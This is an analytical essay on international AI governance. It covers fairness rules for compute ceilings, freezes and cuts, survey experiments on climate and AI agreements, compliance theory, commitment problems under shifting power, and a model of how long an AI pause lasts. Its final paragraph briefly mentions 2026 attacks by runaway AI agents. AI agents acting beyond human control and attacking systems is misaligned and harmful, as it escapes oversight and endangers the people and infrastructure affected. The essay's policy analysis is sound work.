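The freeze looks different if both states were about to expand. Suppose A would have reached 200 units next year and B 60. A can say that it gives up 100 units of growth and B only 40. B can answer that the freeze stops it from catching up, because A's lead would have fallen from 5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. Both calculations are correct, and each government would choose the one that helped its case.

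The three rules also differ in how much safety they provide. If training a dangerous model took 30 units, the ceiling would stop both A and B from doing it, but the freeze and the cut, which A prefers, would stop only B. A might consider that safe, but B would not.

People also judge fairness by different standards. *Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun, 2020) found in a national survey that both equality (everyone gets the same) and equity (shares depend on what each party contributes) strongly affected Americans' support for trade deals. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) notes that superpowers complain about carrying too much of the burden of collective defence, while fast-growing economies such as China object to disproportionate economic harm from environmental rules. In AI talks, the United States could similarly point to the size of its sacrifice, and China to the growth it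 would lose.

Negotiators can mix the rules. If A cut its stock to 60 and B stayed at 20, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1 and A would keep a lead. They can also compensate one side with something else, as they did for Japan in 1922 with the freeze on Pacific bases. Such packages are harder to explain at home than a single equal number, which may be one reason governments like measures that seem to impose identical duties.

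### Experiments with climate agreements

Political scientists have mostly used climate agreements to test what the public thinks of reciprocity. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked people in the United States, France, Germany and Britain to judge hypothetical agreements, and varied the features at random to measure the effect of each one.

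*A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) reports on a study with 8,500 participants. Support for a climate agreement fell by 10 percentage points when average household costs rose from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, and grew by about 15 points when the number of participating countries increased from 20 to 80. People also preferred agreements with independent monitoring and penalties for countries that missed their targets. Changes in design could turn majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the countries and raise support in the United States from 29 to 47 percent.

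An agreement among 80 countries would do more for the climate than one with fewer members, so respondents may have preferred it for its effect rather than for reciprocity. For AI limits, the number of members would matter much less than whether the United States and China were among them.

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) examines whether people want their country to act on climate change only if others do. In a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, 79 percent of respondents wanted their country to do as much as possible even if others did less. In a World Bank survey of sixteen countries, 86 percent wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8 percent wanted it to act only if they did.

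Tingley and Tomz then gave 708 American adults five scenarios, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored each answer from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when other countries increased their use. The respondents, recruited online, included twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

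In a further experiment, the same people read about a country that had promised to reduce its use of fossil fuels and then greatly increased it. For about half of them, chosen at random, the country had made the promise in a treaty:

| What the United States should do | No treaty | Treaty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% | 11 |
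| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% | 14 |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% | −7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The respondents wanted to punish the country, but hardly any wanted to do so by doing the same thing. An AI limit that parties enforce by resuming their own training would rely on that kind of retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because burning more coal harms whoever retaliates, while many people would see renewed training as self-defence. The treaty's effect may apply better to AI. Americans who wanted to punish China for ignoring an AI incident could not now point to a signed text, because the two governments issued separate announcements.

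Other climate studies partly disagree about how much foreign behaviour affects public support. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They found that both publics cared strongly about other countries' contributions, but that failures elsewhere were unlikely to undermine support for the agreement. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* instead presents joint action as an important reason people support costly policies. These results are compatible if people are more willing to act when others join but do not want their own country to stop when others fail.

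How a government words its offer may also matter. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, in which only unconditional pledges raised public support in other countries for ambitious policies. Governments seeking specific reciprocity usually say "we will if you will". This conditional wording protects the government that uses it, but it did not raise foreign public support in these experiments.

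### Surveys about AI, and what they say about negotiators

No comparable experiment on AI has varied what a rival country does. The closest is a survey experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals that differed in whether safety or innovation came first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

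Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, but only about three points more likely if it made the rules international. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI. The two leading AI powers were exceptions, with Chinese respondents preferring national rules and Americans showing no clear preference. In China, the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant.

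A RAND survey of 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 found a more favourable attitude to joint oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Yet among those who named an institution they would trust to manage and operate advanced AI, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational option. But the most common single answer was "None of the above", which probably means that many Americans had no firm view.

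American voters also appear willing to risk their country's lead over China. In an April 2026 poll by Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might fall behind (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The poll asked voters to choose between rules and the lead, and did not offer rules that would also bind China, as a treaty would.

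These respondents compared packages that a researcher had written, whereas a negotiator decides what to offer, has confidential information and may reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others, but did not differ significantly from them on international rules. Even these respondents, who might be lawyers or company managers, are poor substitutes for diplomats with instructions from a president.

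*Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2014) uses a laboratory bargaining game to compare "prosocial" people, who give weight to what others receive, with "proself" people, who mainly want more for themselves. It measured how much each person offered, which offers people accepted and how often pairs failed to agree. Prosocial players took less advantage of a strong bargaining position. The paper also draws on archives of British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars to argue that fairness and reciprocity matter among real diplomats. If so, a change of negotiator could change the outcome even when both countries' interests stay the same.

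Public opinion can also be a poor guide to what governments do. Most Americans and Europeans told pollsters in 2009 that they wanted climate action regardless of what other countries did, but their governments did much less. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may have blocked action, or that leaders may have delayed it to extract concessions from other countries. The surveys are better evidence of which AI agreements a government could defend to its public than of what it would demand in negotiations.

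### Does good compliance mean that small steps work?

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article argues for starting small because states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. It says the regimes for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical measures. For AI, it suggests common definitions of serious incidents and a reporting window of about 72 hours, as in New York's RAISE Act. Small steps do little harm if they fail, and they give officials practice in working with their counterparts. VOA's experts thought that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that Washington and Beijing were serious about keeping their channel open.

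Countries would probably comply very well with an agreement built from rules they already have, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why this would prove little in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties. The Chayeses concluded that most violations happen because rules are unclear or states lack the means to comply, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

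Downs and his colleagues argued that states keep most treaties because most require little beyond what states would have done anyway. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements therefore cannot show that states would keep a deep one without punishment for cheating.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates their point. Let x be the depth of a limit. Suppose mutual compliance is worth 4x more per quarter than having no agreement (R − P = 4x), and a secret cheater gains a further x² (T − R = x²), because cheating pays disproportionately more when the other side is holding back further. The condition for compliance, d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), then becomes

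d^k ≥ x² / (x² + 4x) = x / (x + 4).

If d is 0.95, each depth allows a different delay before inspectors discover cheating:

| Depth of the limit (x) | Required d^k | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 31 quarters |
| 2 | 0.33 | 21 quarters |
| 4 | 0.50 | 13 quarters |
| 8 | 0.67 | 7 quarters |

Governments that needed eight quarters to detect cheating could sustain any of the first three agreements, but not the deepest one. If they signed only agreements they could sustain, an observer would see perfect compliance but learn nothing about whether the deepest agreement would hold.

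The AI and arms cases broadly fit this argument. No government has meaningfully violated the New Delhi Declaration, because it requires almost nothing. The naval treaty required far more, and its parties evaded it before Japan left. The Montreal Protocol required large changes and still succeeded, but its members could restrict trade with countries that didn't join.

However, a shallow agreement can still be valuable. The 1963 hotline barely changed what either superpower did from day to day, and neither would have gained by cutting the cable, so it did not need enforcement. An AI incident channel could be just as shallow and still prevent a war. Downs and his colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a channel is evidence that compute limits would work, but their argument does not count against having the channel.

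### Promises that shifting power can undo

Two governments may both prefer an agreement to a race and still fail to reach one if the balance of power is changing quickly. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why. A state that expects to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but once stronger it will have good reason to demand new terms. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if both know exactly what they would lose by fighting.

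For AI, the equivalent of fighting could be an all-out race. Suppose two states can share benefits from AI worth 100 units, 10 this year and 90 later. If the leader races now, it expects to get 70 and the follower 15, with the other 15 destroyed by the race. Both would prefer to split the benefits 78 to 22. But suppose that after a year of restraint the follower would catch up and could secure 45 of the remaining 90, whatever it had promised. Even if the follower let the leader have all 10 units this year, the leader would end up with only 55, so it would race now.

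If the follower could secure only 25 of the 90 after that year, the leader could get as much as 75 by waiting, and the two could make a deal. The size of the shift in power therefore matters more than whether one happens. With AI, each government could believe it is the one losing power. American officials may fear that China will catch up during a pause, while Chinese officials may fear that American systems will soon speed up their own development and make the American lead permanent.

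Powell's argument also covers bargaining over sources of power, such as advanced chips. Every chip the United States sold in return for a safety commitment would make China less dependent on the next delivery. Selling the chips in batches helps only if no single batch shifts the balance of power by more than the agreement is worth to the United States.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause could become harder to keep even if both sides obey it. In the example, a follower starts six months behind the leader. Both pause development but continue safety research and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress had come from ideas spreading from the leader, and fewer of these remain to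 be learned as the gap closes.

After two years of pause, the follower would have so much more computing power that it could catch up in 5.74 months. The leader would have less time to respond to a violation, so it would need more monitoring to deter one. Monitoring costs money, and at some point it costs more than one of the countries gains from the pause:

| Assumption in Gan's example | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
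|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both carry out matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for each country's gains. He counts monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could shorten the periods. A cap on new chips, as MIRI proposes, would lengthen them by slowing the growth of the follower's computing power.

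Gan also finds that an agreement is harder to keep when the two countries are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The common ceiling of 20 units in the earlier example would create this equality. The rule that the weaker side would consider balanced could therefore require the most monitoring.

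### Do small steps build or replace deeper ones?

If the balance is changing quickly, spending years on small steps can make a deeper agreement harder to reach. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint will become politically harder as the economy, armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI. It suggests letting people keep using existing systems, so that stopping further development would require less sacrifice. Growing dependence is a reason to act early, but a government that rushed into a deep agreement it could not enforce might also lose several years.

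Near-term concessions are also much easier to defend at home than long-horizon proposals, even for a leader who believes the larger measure would do more good. A halt of the kind MIRI proposes would require both countries to give up valuable research and trust in a benefit they might never see, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. An incident channel could prove useful the first time someone used it.

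A small step is most likely to lead to further ones when it makes the next step easier or creates a new reason to take it. In the ozone negotiations, new evidence gave governments a reason to go further, and substitute chemicals made it easier. The partial nuclear test ban, by contrast, relieved some of the pressure for a comprehensive one. Setting a date for the next step is not enough by itself, since governments dropped the common thresholds they had hoped to propose after the Seoul summit.

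The incident channel could lead to stricter rules or help leaders avoid them. The domestic reporting rules it needs would give officials practice in collecting compute reports. But a leader who wanted to avoid stricter rules could cite the channel as proof that he had already acted. Officials who want it to lead to stricter rules could write a review into it, for example after every tenth alert or after any incident that shut down a hospital or power station.

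*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes another route to depth, in which states that want a demanding agreement make one among themselves and admit the others later. If they begin with everyone, the most reluctant members will keep the rules weak. This approach could suit shared evaluation, because a few institutes could agree on strict tests before inviting China to join. It would not work as well for compute limits, since an agreement that began without the United States or China would leave out much of frontier AI development.

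### Domestic politics, companies and disbelief

Domestic politics may matter more than the terms of an agreement. The explanations so far have assumed that governments want safer AI and struggle over the terms, but the American position at the summits changed with the administration. The Geneva talks lapsed for the same reason, although verification had not become any harder. Public opinion is a less likely cause, since the American surveys offer little evidence that voters are demanding a race, and so many people are undecided that leaders have considerable freedom. Finke adds that few countries have good data on support for limiting AI.

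Company influence is another possible explanation, and it probably softened the wording on testing in the Paris Declaration, which companies signed alongside governments. Economic interest affects ordinary citizens' views too. *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) found that people who worked in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to support climate cooperation. Reciprocal or altruistic people were about 10 points more supportive.

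Companies do not always get what they want. The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026 at the expense of firms that sell to China. President Trump also rejected calls for restraint while the heads of several leading laboratories were endorsing a slower pace. Company influence explains the soft wording on testing better than it explains the absence of limits on compute.

Governments' doubts about the danger would explain more of the pattern. A government that considers a catastrophe unlikely has little reason to give up computing power, but it may still accept a cheap warning system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that experts, governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, and that this makes a moratorium on superintelligence more feasible. It cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, and it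 presents the Bletchley Declaration as a political response to expert warnings. Yet the summit declarations became weaker after Bletchley, so the people who sign agreements evidently do not always share the concerns of experts and voters.

Spending is a better sign of what governments believe. A government that wanted compute limits and lacked only a way to check compliance would presumably be paying engineers to develop the necessary devices. The American institute's small budget does not suggest much urgency, though intelligence agencies may be doing this work in secret.

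If verification is the main obstacle, better devices for checking compliance should make limits possible without a new scare, whereas if leaders mainly doubt the danger, a serious accident should lead governments to accept even crude inspections with existing tools. In 2026, the alarm over Mythos and the attacks by runaway agents led to talks and an incident channel but no limits. Either these events were too mild to convince leaders of the danger, or leaders who took it seriously still feared each other more.
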